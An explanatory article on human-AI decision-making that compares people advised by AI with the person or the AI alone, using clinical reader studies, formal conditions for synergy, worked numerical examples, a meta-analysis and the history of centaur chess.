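# Whether a person advised by AI decides better than the person or the AI alone

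## What is compared when a person decides with an AI advisor

In AI-advised decision-making, a computer program gives a person a recommendation about a case, and the person makes the decision. For example, software marks a suspicious area on an X-ray for a doctor, a judge sees a risk score in a defendant's file, or a private user asks a chatbot a question before acting. The person and the program together form a composite system, or pair. Researchers study whether the pair makes better decisions than either would alone.

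Twelve radiologists at Italian hospitals classified lesions on MRI scans of the knee. They gave one diagnosis without help, then a final one after seeing the opinion of a simulated AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed the results in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* The radiologists alone were right in 76% of readings, the AI alone in 80%, and the radiologists with the AI's opinion in 77%.

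Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, named the two comparisons these figures allow. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The knee readers with AI were one percentage point more accurate than the readers alone, which is augmentation, but three points less accurate than the AI alone, so they did not achieve synergy. This can happen when the AI is more accurate than the person and its advice closes only part of the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation without synergy on average across 106 experiments, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer studies of generative AI.

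Which comparison matters depends on the options open to whoever sets up the system. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it may be enough to test for augmentation. Where the AI could do the job alone, a hospital that tests only for augmentation may end up with a person-AI pair that is less accurate than the AI alone. Some tasks have no AI-alone baseline. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that when the outcome is how much a student learns, an improvement over the unaided person can count as augmentation but is not evidence of synergy.

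### The eight cases

The percentages do not show how the pair reached its score. Each reading has a first judgement, a piece of advice and a final decision. Each of these can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible cases. The last column gives the number of knee readings in each case.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What happened | Knee readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | shared error; some studies count it as over-reliance | 82 |
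| wrong | wrong | right | corrective override | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance (harmful override) | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | the advice corrects the person | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | corrective override | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance (harmful override) | 11 |
| right | right | right | agreement on the right answer | 947 |

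Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An override is a final decision that departs from the advice. It is corrective if the advice was wrong and the final decision is right, and harmful if the advice was right and the final decision is wrong.

In the knee study, the AI was right in 1,242 of the 1,548 readings. The radiologists lost 249 of those right answers through harmful overrides and gained 203 others through corrective ones, so the pair had 1,196 right answers, 46 fewer than the AI alone. A pair does worse than its AI whenever harmful overrides outnumber corrective ones, and Campagner and colleagues base their formal conditions for synergy on this kind of count. The radiologists did slightly better than they had before seeing the advice, because they corrected 47 of their wrong diagnoses and changed 32 right ones to wrong.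 That net gain of 15 readings is small, so the study is more useful as an illustration than as proof that the advice helped.

Researchers do not agree on what to call the eight cases. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing vocabularies. In the traditional one, over-reliance means any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. A narrower definition, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, excludes cases where the person had already made the same mistake, because nobody can infer reliance when the first judgement and the advice agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. In the third vocabulary, Cabitza and colleagues sort cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed, and they use the odd label "beneficial over-reliance" when a person rightly accepts a correction.

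The choice of count changes the measured rate of over-reliance. The radiologists over-relied in 103 of the 306 readings with wrong advice (34%) on the traditional count, but in 21 of 223 (9%) on the narrower one. The narrower terms also make it easier to see that their larger failing was not taking correct advice. In the 284 readings where they began wrong and the AI was right, they changed their minds only 46 times.

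### Why people follow or reject advice

Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes that may result from automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it came from a machine. A table of right and wrong answers cannot establish either tendency. A radiologist who keeps a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice may distrust machines, but may also stick to first opinions no matter who disagrees, or may have felt sure of this one. The literature does not always separate these explanations. To isolate algorithm aversion, an experimenter would have to tell some people that the advice came from a machine and others that the same advice came from a colleague.

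Whether a person is wise to override an AI depends partly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the advice is right. When a well-calibrated person or AI gives diagnoses with 80% confidence, four in five are correct. But an AI that is right in 80% of readings would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "80%" to every one of them, and a radiologist still couldn't tell which fifth to reject. To be useful, confidence must also be higher in the cases where the AI is right than in those where it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues stress the corresponding human skill, metacognitive sensitivity, by which they mean a person's ability to judge how reliable their own opinion and the machine's are in the case at hand.

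How much a pair could gain depends on error correlation, the degree to which the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. If they are always wrong together, choosing between their answers cannot help. In the knee study both were wrong in 83 readings, where fully independent errors would have produced about 73, so the overlap was only a little above chance. At least one of the two was right in the remaining 95% of readings, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 95%, against the 77% that the radiologists reached. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses the better answer in each case as the benchmark for a pair. This is a far harder test than synergy, because a pair that only picks one of the two answers can at best equal it.

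### Four arrangements

In the knee study, as in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 also asked people for their own judgement before showing the advice. Only that design yields all eight cases. If a doctor first sees a scan with the software's mark already on it, the study has no record of what she would have concluded without the mark.

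Human review of AI decisions resembles AI advice, but the program's output takes effect unless a person stops it. If a clerk reviewing automated refusals of benefit claims does nothing, the refusals stand, whereas a doctor advised by AI still has to make the diagnosis. The records left by an inattentive reviewer look much the same as those left by one who checked each file and agreed.

In statistical combination, the person and the AI judge the case independently, and a fixed rule, not the person, merges their answers into a final decision. The rule may average two probabilities. It may report a disease only if both find it, which reduces false alarms, or if either does, which reduces missed cases. Combination can also serve as a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares advised people with the best result obtainable from the information in their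 own predictions and the AI's recommendations together. This helps to show whether a pair fell short because neither had much information the other lacked, or because the person used good information badly.

In the last arrangement, deferral, an AI decides the cases it can handle and passes the hard ones to a person. Some versions send each case either to the model or to one of several human experts. Only one party decides each case, so there is no advice to override, and the typical error is sending a case to the wrong party.

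Results from one arrangement may not apply to another. The radiologists failed to pick out the AI's mistakes, which is a reason to doubt the value of giving them the last word, but a formula might still have made good use of their first diagnoses.

### Trust, reliability and accountability

Raees and Papangelis use "trust" for an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and "reliance" for observable behaviour. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, regardless of how anyone feels about it. The three do not always occur together. A nurse may rely on software she distrusts because her employer requires it, and someone else may trust a program highly because it tends to agree with him. Questionnaires about trust are therefore poor evidence that people follow advice at the right moments.

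Reliability, meaning how often a decision is right, is also only one of the things people want from a decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that synergy measures only relative accuracy, and only once the right answers are known. An unskilled person and a bad program can achieve synergy if they are wrong less often together than either is alone, even if they are still often wrong. A pair can also become more accurate across all patients while making errors more often in one group of them.

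The moral quality of a decision is separate from its accuracy and harder to score. It depends on whether the decision treats the people it affects fairly and gives due weight to what is at stake for them. Many moral questions have no agreed answers, so decisions about them can't be scored in a table like the one above. Accountability concerns who must explain a decision and answer for it. The radiologist who signs the final diagnosis remains accountable for it whether or not her involvement made it more accurate, and some defenders of human decision-makers may care about that accountability. Showing that human involvement keeps someone accountable requires different evidence from showing that it improves accuracy.

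### From clinical prediction to freestyle chess

Researchers were comparing human and mechanical judgement long before present-day AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of clinicians who weigh a patient's data in their heads with those of formulas that combine the data mechanically. The 20 or so comparisons then available favoured the formulas. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the clinicians' informal method was more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, judged that his early conclusion had held up extremely well. Some of the formulas still depended on human judgement, because they used clinicians' own ratings of their patients.

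Meehl's comparison did not include a person working with a formula, but he described a situation in which the pair should decide better than either alone. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. Such "broken leg" cases are the standard argument for leaving a person in charge, but people also see exceptions where there are none. For the pair to do better, according to Campagner and colleagues, the person must identify real exceptions more often than he or she invents them. In the knee study, the radiologists kept their first diagnosis against wrong advice in 202 readings and against right advice in 238.

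The best-known example of a pair that did win comes from chess. In freestyle tournaments, which ran from 2005 to 2008, players could use any help they liked, and teams of people and chess programs ("engines") became known as centaurs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported that two amateurs with three computers beat a field that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had started computer-assisted matches, concluded from this result that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer. His essay is quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), centaurs in those years outperformed both the best humans and the best machines.

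In freestyle chess, people playing with engines may have had a smaller advantage over engines alone than the popular story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 were freestyle. But the freestyle players' average error per move was slightly larger than that of the engines playing alone. Many teams also ran several engines at once, so part of their advantage over a single engine may have come from the extra engines.

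That advantage did not last. The human's job had often been to choose between engines that recommended different moves. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes how engines became too strong for a human to do this usefully, and a program took over the choosing. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, a Lichess forum post in the thread *ELO rating* reports 126 draws and no decisive games in the world championship that began in 2022. The writer concludes that humans no longer matter at that level. A forum post is weak evidence, and there could also be this many draws because both sides played too well to lose, which would leave a human partner nothing to correct.

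*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that how people add value has changed. Shoresh's simulations give that view some support. He paired a chess program that imitates human play with a much stronger engine and found considerable potential for synergy, if something could recognise which to follow in a given position. He trained a network with no chess expertise to make that choice, and it did so better than a chess expert.

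## When a pair can beat its better member

When a person and an AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. If the person makes the final decision and picks the right answer often enough in these cases, the pair will be more accurate than either member alone. How often the person must be right depends on how accurate each member is and how much their errors overlap.

### A worked example

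Suppose a doctor and two AIs separately judge whether each of 100 patients has a disease. The doctor judges 80 correctly, the first AI 90, and an improved AI 97. The table shows how the doctor's answers might line up with each AI's. The fractions are averages over many such groups of patients.

| | AI right about 90 | AI right about 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 78.5 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 18.5 |
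| Only the doctor right | 6 | 1.5 |
| Neither right | 4 | 1.5 |

The doctor then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. If she keeps every answer that the AI shares, she and the 90% AI start with 74 right answers, and the rest of their score depends on how she settles the 22 disagreements.

If she yields to the AI in 80% of all disagreements, no matter who is right, she accepts 12.8 of the 16 correct pieces of advice and rejects 1.2 of the 6 wrong ones. The pair then scores 74 + 12.8 + 1.2 = 88, which is eight more than she would get alone and two fewer than the AI. Yielding more often would raise the score to at most 90, which she would reach by always yielding. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the same point about studies in which the AI is more accurate than the person. People in these studies can improve simply by following every piece of advice,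 which raises the question of why a person should take part at all unless an ethical or legal reason requires it.

To beat the AI, the doctor has to yield more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. If she yields in 90% of the disagreements where the AI is right and in 50% of those where it is wrong, she accepts 14.4 correct pieces of advice and rejects 1.6. She also rejects 3 wrong ones. Her rejections correct 3 errors and introduce 1.6, so the pair now scores 91.4, which is 1.4 more than the AI alone.

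Overriding the AI would introduce an error in 16 of the 22 disagreements and correct one in only 6. For the pair to beat the AI alone, the doctor must be more than 16/6, or about 2.7, times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. This doctor is five times as likely, since she overrides it 50% of the time when it is wrong and 10% when it is right.

The same skill is not enough with the 97% AI. The pair scores 78.5 + 16.65 + 0.75 = 95.9, which is 1.1 less than the AI alone, because the required ratio rises to 18.5/1.5, or about 12.3. Even if the doctor caught every AI error she could, she would gain only 1.5 right answers. To beat the AI, she would then have to yield in more than 91.9% of the disagreements where the AI is right. With the 90% AI, that threshold was 62.5%.

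The doctor also has less to contribute. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the share of cases where the person is right and the AI wrong the "opportunity". It equals the AI's error rate times the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Here the error rate falls from 10% to 3% and the doctor's accuracy on those cases falls from 60% to 50%, so the opportunity shrinks from 6% to 1.5% of all cases. As chess engines improved, human partners in freestyle chess lost their value in much the same way.

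The opportunity depends on how correlated the doctor's and the AI's errors are, as well as on their accuracies. With an 80% doctor and a 90% AI, it can be anywhere from zero to 10%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measures the overlap by "excess joint error", the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. This is the covariance of the two sets of errors. In the example with the 90% AI, where both are wrong in 4% of cases, it is 4% − (10% × 20%) = 2 percentage points.

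### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for yes-or-no decisions. Their model uses only how often each of the eight cases occurs. They define three conditions:

- Agreement: the pair keeps every answer that both members gave.
- Human Correction: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
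- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

Under Agreement, a pair achieves synergy exactly when Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both hold. If the AI is the more accurate member, Human Correction is enough, because it then implies Algorithmic Correction. If the person is more accurate, Algorithmic Correction is enough.

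People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. A further theorem shows that the pair can then beat its better member only if the surplus from each kind of correction exceeds the net loss from abandoning shared answers. In a study of spinal X-rays, clinicians dropped 16 right answers that the AI had also given and corrected 10 errors that it had also made, a net loss of six. They still achieved synergy because their other corrections gained far more than that.

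Campagner and colleagues also show that "appropriate reliance" does not guarantee synergy. By their definition, people rely appropriately if they accept right advice more often than they reject it and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. Suppose that when a doctor disagrees with the 97%-accurate AI, she accepts its advice 90% of the time if it is right and rejects it 60% of the time if it is wrong. She meets the definition, but her pair scores about 96%, still below the AI alone.

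The theorems make no assumptions about how people think, so they apply very widely. But they do little more than tally outcomes, so a hospital can learn from them what to count, but not whether its doctors will meet the conditions.

### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against the knee study and six other clinical studies of the same design. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. The last two columns of the table cover cases where the clinician's first judgement differed from the advice, and give rates calculated from the published counts.

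| Study | Person | AI | Pair | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
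| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

Only the last three pairs achieved synergy. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can prevent synergy because people come to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

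The counts do not fit that explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians rejected 85% to 91% of the wrong advice, a larger share than in two of the three successes. They fell short because they also rejected most of the right advice.

In two of the endoscopy studies, clinicians judging inflammatory lesions and clinicians judging ulcerative colitis rejected right advice equally often, and the lesion group rejected more of the wrong advice. Yet only the colitis group achieved synergy. The colitis clinicians were more accurate than their AI, so sticking to their own answers was usually safe. The lesion clinicians were less accurate than theirs, and they wrongly overrode it 350 times and correctly overrode it 336 times. The trap may therefore be no more than the rising bar in the worked example.

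Seven studies with different tasks, clinicians and AIs cannot establish whether a stronger AI makes people correct it less. An experimenter would have to vary the AI's accuracy and keep everything else the same.

### Why confidence is not enough

If the doctor and the AI both state how confident they are, following the more confident one can lead to worse decisions than either would make alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, each member gives a probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed rule turns the probabilities into a decision. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate member, whatever the cases. They showed that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except when another member is completely certain.

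The method of their proof yields a small example with 22 patients in two groups of 11. Each group has two healthy patients and nine ill ones. In group A, the doctor gives an 80% chance of disease to ten patients, eight of whom are ill, and is rightly certain that the eleventh is ill. The AI gives a 33% chance to three patients, the two healthy ones and the one the doctor is certain about, and is rightly certain that the other eight are ill. In group B, the doctor and the AI swap roles. Both are calibrated, and each alone makes three mistakes, two in one group and one in the other.

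If the more confident member decides each case, the pair wrongly calls the two healthy patients in group A ill, because the doctor's 80% is further from 50% than the AI's 33%. The same happens in group B, where the AI gives the 80%. The pair makes four mistakes, one more than either member alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

The doctor's 80% was accurate across her ten patients, but the two patients to whom the AI gave 33% were both healthy. Anyone with enough records of past cases could have learned that this combination of predictions means the patient is healthy, and would have made no mistakes. Peng and colleagues therefore see two ways around their result, which are independent predictions or data on how the members' predictions and the right answers occur together. They doubt that anyone can ensure that a person's predictions and an AI's are independent, so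 they put more hope in the data.

Without either, one safe strategy remains, in which the same member decides every case and the other steps in only when certain, to stop obvious mistakes. Being 95% confident is not enough. Because the model assumes calibration, a member must never be wrong when claiming certainty, and few doctors or programs could show that they meet this standard.

The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible sets of cases, and its main point is that even calibrated confidence in each case provides none. A particular hospital may still achieve synergy with a rule that would fail elsewhere. Campagner and colleagues miss the main point and overstate the result when they describe it as making synergy generally impossible for rules that use only the members' overall accuracy. The theorem covers only fixed rules for yes-or-no decisions, scored by the number of mistakes.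 Peng and colleagues note that simple averaging is reliable if the score is instead the squared error of a probability. A doctor may also know things that the two probabilities leave out, such as that the AI does badly on blurred scans.

### Weighted averages

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, modelled pairs that give each member a weight. They divided cases into types and assumed that, for each type, the pair's average error lies between the person's and the algorithm's. Weights that are the same for every type cannot produce synergy, because the pair's overall error is then a weighted average of the two members' overall errors. For example, the doctor who yielded to the AI in 80% of all disagreements scored 88 with its help, which is 20% of her own 80 plus 80% of the AI's 90. Synergy is also impossible if one member is at least as accurate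 as the other on every type of case.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with an example in which doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and an algorithm is off by 0.5. The patients are of two equally common types.

| Doctors' error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1, type 2) | Weight on doctors (type 1, type 2) | Pair's average error |
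|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctors trust themselves on the wrong patients, and the pair does worse than either member. In the middle row, they choose sensible weights, but the members' strengths differ too little for synergy. Only the bottom row has both sensible weights and strengths that differ enough for synergy.

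In general, synergy requires a covariance to be larger than a product. The product is the gap between the members' average errors times the average weight on the less accurate member, here the doctors. The covariance is between that weight and the algorithm's relative weakness, meaning how much worse than usual the algorithm does on a type of case, minus how much worse than usual the doctors do. In the bottom row, the covariance is 0.175 and the product is 0.125, so the pair's gain over the algorithm is 0.05. In the middle row, the product is the same but the covariance is only 0.1, so there is no synergy.

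A pair can beat its better member even when both members find the same cases hard. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctors and the AI both have higher error on type 1 cases than on type 2. The doctors' error is much higher than the AI's on type 1 (1.48 against 0.53) and much lower on type 2 (0.02 against 0.47). The pair's error is again 0.45.

In this model, synergy requires that at least one type of patient fare worse than with the doctors alone. In the bottom row of the table, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. The pair can improve on the doctors for every type only if the algorithm is more accurate than the doctors for every type, and then synergy is impossible. The worse outcome for one type is a matter of fairness if the types correspond to groups such as men and women.

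These results concern averages of errors, and averaging the answers themselves can give a different result. When the right dose of a drug is 10 units and the doctor proposes 8 and the AI 12, each is off by two, but their average is right. Donahue and colleagues' assumptions exclude such cases. Ferrario shows that for numerical estimates, a weighted average that uses the same weights in every case can beat even the better answer in each case. This works when the doctor's estimate tends to lie on the same side of the AI's estimate as the truth.

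### Correlated errors and confidence

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) found less overlap between the errors of a person and a program than between those of two people or two programs. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same 4,800 images. The researchers fitted a statistical model to images with known answers and used it to combine the judgements of two people, two programs or one of each. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs.

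In the model, each judge has a signal strength, which measures how clearly the judge separates right labels from wrong ones. For two equally strong judges with correlation ρ, the pair's strength is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times that of either judge alone. A second opinion therefore adds about 8% to the strength when the correlation is 0.7 and about 20% when it is 0.4. A program somewhat less accurate than a person can thus be a more useful partner than a second person if it is less correlated with the first.

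A mixed pair loses its advantage if the person and the program differ too much in ability. With these rounded correlations and equal noise, the formulas imply that a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of programs only if the stronger member's signal is less than about 27% stronger than the other's. Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow range in their data. Even with no correlation between person and program, a large enough gap in ability would rule out the advantage. But beating both kinds of pair is a different test from synergy.

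Confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted images, combining bare answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the program's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, and a correction for the mistakes each tended to make on particular categories, accuracy reached 74.8%. The combining model had learned from known answers how the two members' judgements were related, so this result does not contradict Peng and colleagues.

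A formula combined the judgements, and nobody in the experiment received advice. The results show that the two members' judgements contained useful information, but a person might have used it badly. Newer systems have also overtaken the image classifiers in the experiment, so the correlations may be different today. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the theoretical part of the work treats quantities such as the correlation as known, and that uncertainty about them may make the gains harder to achieve.

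### The ideal decision-maker

Researchers compare real people with an ideal decision-maker to tell whether they lacked information or misused what they had. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each combination of human judgement, AI advice and right answer occurs, and always makes the best choice given those frequencies.

According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), advice never makes a person's decisions worse on average if she uses it correctly. Her gain depends on what the AI adds to what she already knows, so it grows with the AI's accuracy and shrinks as their information overlaps more or her own expertise increases. The model implies that real users who do worse with advice than without it are misusing it.

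One form of misuse is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and the doctor's reading of a scan raises this to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also reports 80%. If it reached that figure from independent evidence, such as a blood test, the odds multiply to 16 to 1 and the chance becomes 94%. If it relied on the same shadow on the scan, the chance is still 80%, and a doctor who concludes 94% is overconfident.

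*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a way to find information that people have missed. The researcher gives the ideal decision-maker a record of people's decisions, adds another piece of information, and calculates how much her results improve. A large improvement means that people could have done better by using that information, while a small one means that they had already used it or that it had little value for the task. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses such a test to find what the AI's predictions add to human decisions, and vice versa. If human decisions add nothing to the AI's predictions, even an ideal decision-maker could not use them to improve on the AI.

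In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Ziyang Guo and colleagues divide the loss from misusing the AI's advice into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

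In the worked example with the 90% AI, the doctor who scored 91.4 yielded in 17.4 of the 22 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who recognised every error would score 96. If that decision-maker had to yield 17.4 times, they would accept all 16 correct pieces of advice and 1.4 wrong ones, and score 94.6. The doctor's reliance loss is therefore 1.4 points and her discrimination loss 3.2. The doctor who scored 88 yielded almost as often, 17.6 times, but her discrimination loss is 6.4, so measuring only how often the two doctors followed the AI would show almost no difference between them.

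Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI of similar accuracy. They followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their judgements, so there could hardly have been synergy however well they used the AI.

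The ideal score is an estimate, because when every case is a different text, nobody can observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like a given one. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues treated the experimental data as the complete truth, which overestimates the ideal score. They then grouped similar cases together, which underestimates it, and reached the same conclusions.

### What the models take as given

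The worked example kept the doctor's rates of yielding the same when the AI improved from 90% to 97%, but a real doctor might well come to trust the better AI more. If she yielded in 98% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 80% of those where it was wrong, the pair would score 96.9%, just below the AI's 97%. None of these theorems predicts what her new rates would be, so researchers have to measure them.

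The doctor's own judgement may change too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* notes that assistance can affect both how accurate people are and how much their errors overlap with the AI's. A doctor who has read scans alongside an AI for a year might have learned from it or started to make its mistakes. Either change would put the four counts at the start of the worked example out of date.

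Counting right answers also gives every mistake the same weight. If missing a disease does more harm than a false alarm, a pair that catches more disease may be better than an AI that gets more answers right overall.

Many decisions have more than two possible answers. If a doctor and an AI suggest different diagnoses, both may be wrong, in which case choosing between them does not help. Ferrario and colleagues point out that the pair may also settle on an answer neither first proposed. For example, the AI's mistaken suggestion might remind the doctor of a third disease. A model in which she can only choose between the two original diagnoses cannot represent any gain from this.

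## What laboratory experiments find on average

Vaccaro and colleagues statistically pooled the results of many laboratory experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, they found augmentation without synergy, meaning that the person with AI did better than the person alone, but not better than whichever of the two did best alone. They searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. Only 74 measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair in enough detail. Those papers contained 106 experiments and 370 results, since many experiments tried several kinds of help or several measures of success.

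### The pooled results

Some of the experiments counted right answers, while others measured the error in a price estimate or the quality of a piece of work. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (average with AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

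The standard deviation measures how spread out individual scores are. N is the number of participants in the two groups. The first bracket shrinks the result slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If people average 75% with the AI and 70% without it, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

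The first row of the table measures augmentation and the others measure synergy.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Pair against better member: decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Pair against better member: creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
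| Pair against better member: person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Pair against better member: AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the person and the AI together would score 6.4 points higher than the person alone, but 2.3 points lower than whichever of the two does better alone. The true gain over the person alone may be smaller, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers are more likely to publish studies in which the AI helps. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two, and that loss remained when they left out any single experiment or paper.

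About 98% of the variation in the synergy results comes from something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular task.

Some of that variation comes from the kind of task. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks rests on 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person and an AI can divide creative work because some parts need human insight and others are routine filling-in, which an AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments gave them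 separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those experiments was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps.

### Hotel reviews and birds

The largest difference in the table is between tasks where the person alone did better than the AI and tasks where the AI alone did better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified photographs of birds. Both tasks used the same interface and source of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

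| Task | Person | AI | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The figures fit this explanation. The hotel pairs scored between the person alone and the AI alone, like the doctor who yielded to right and wrong advice equally often. People who yielded to the AI in 78% of disagreements, no matter who was right, would also have scored 69%. The bird pairs scored higher than either the person or the AI alone, so the participants probably followed the AI more often when it was right. Some of them also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped them choose.

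Across the other experiments, the effect of relative skill is harder to isolate because the tasks also differ in other ways. Pairs with a strong AI could also do worse than the AI alone more often simply because the AI makes fewer errors for the person to correct, as in the worked example with the doctor.

The search ended in June 2023, so the AI systems in these experiments are now old. More accurate AI would move many tasks into the group where pairs did worse than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* found the same average pattern in newer studies of generative AI.

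### Outcome feedback and explanations

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed how the experiments in all 74 papers were run. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and without being told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants this outcome feedback.

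Without outcome feedback, a person can hardly discover that an AI does badly on blurred photographs, for example. Berger and colleagues therefore compared synergy with and without outcome feedback. The table shows the average g, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

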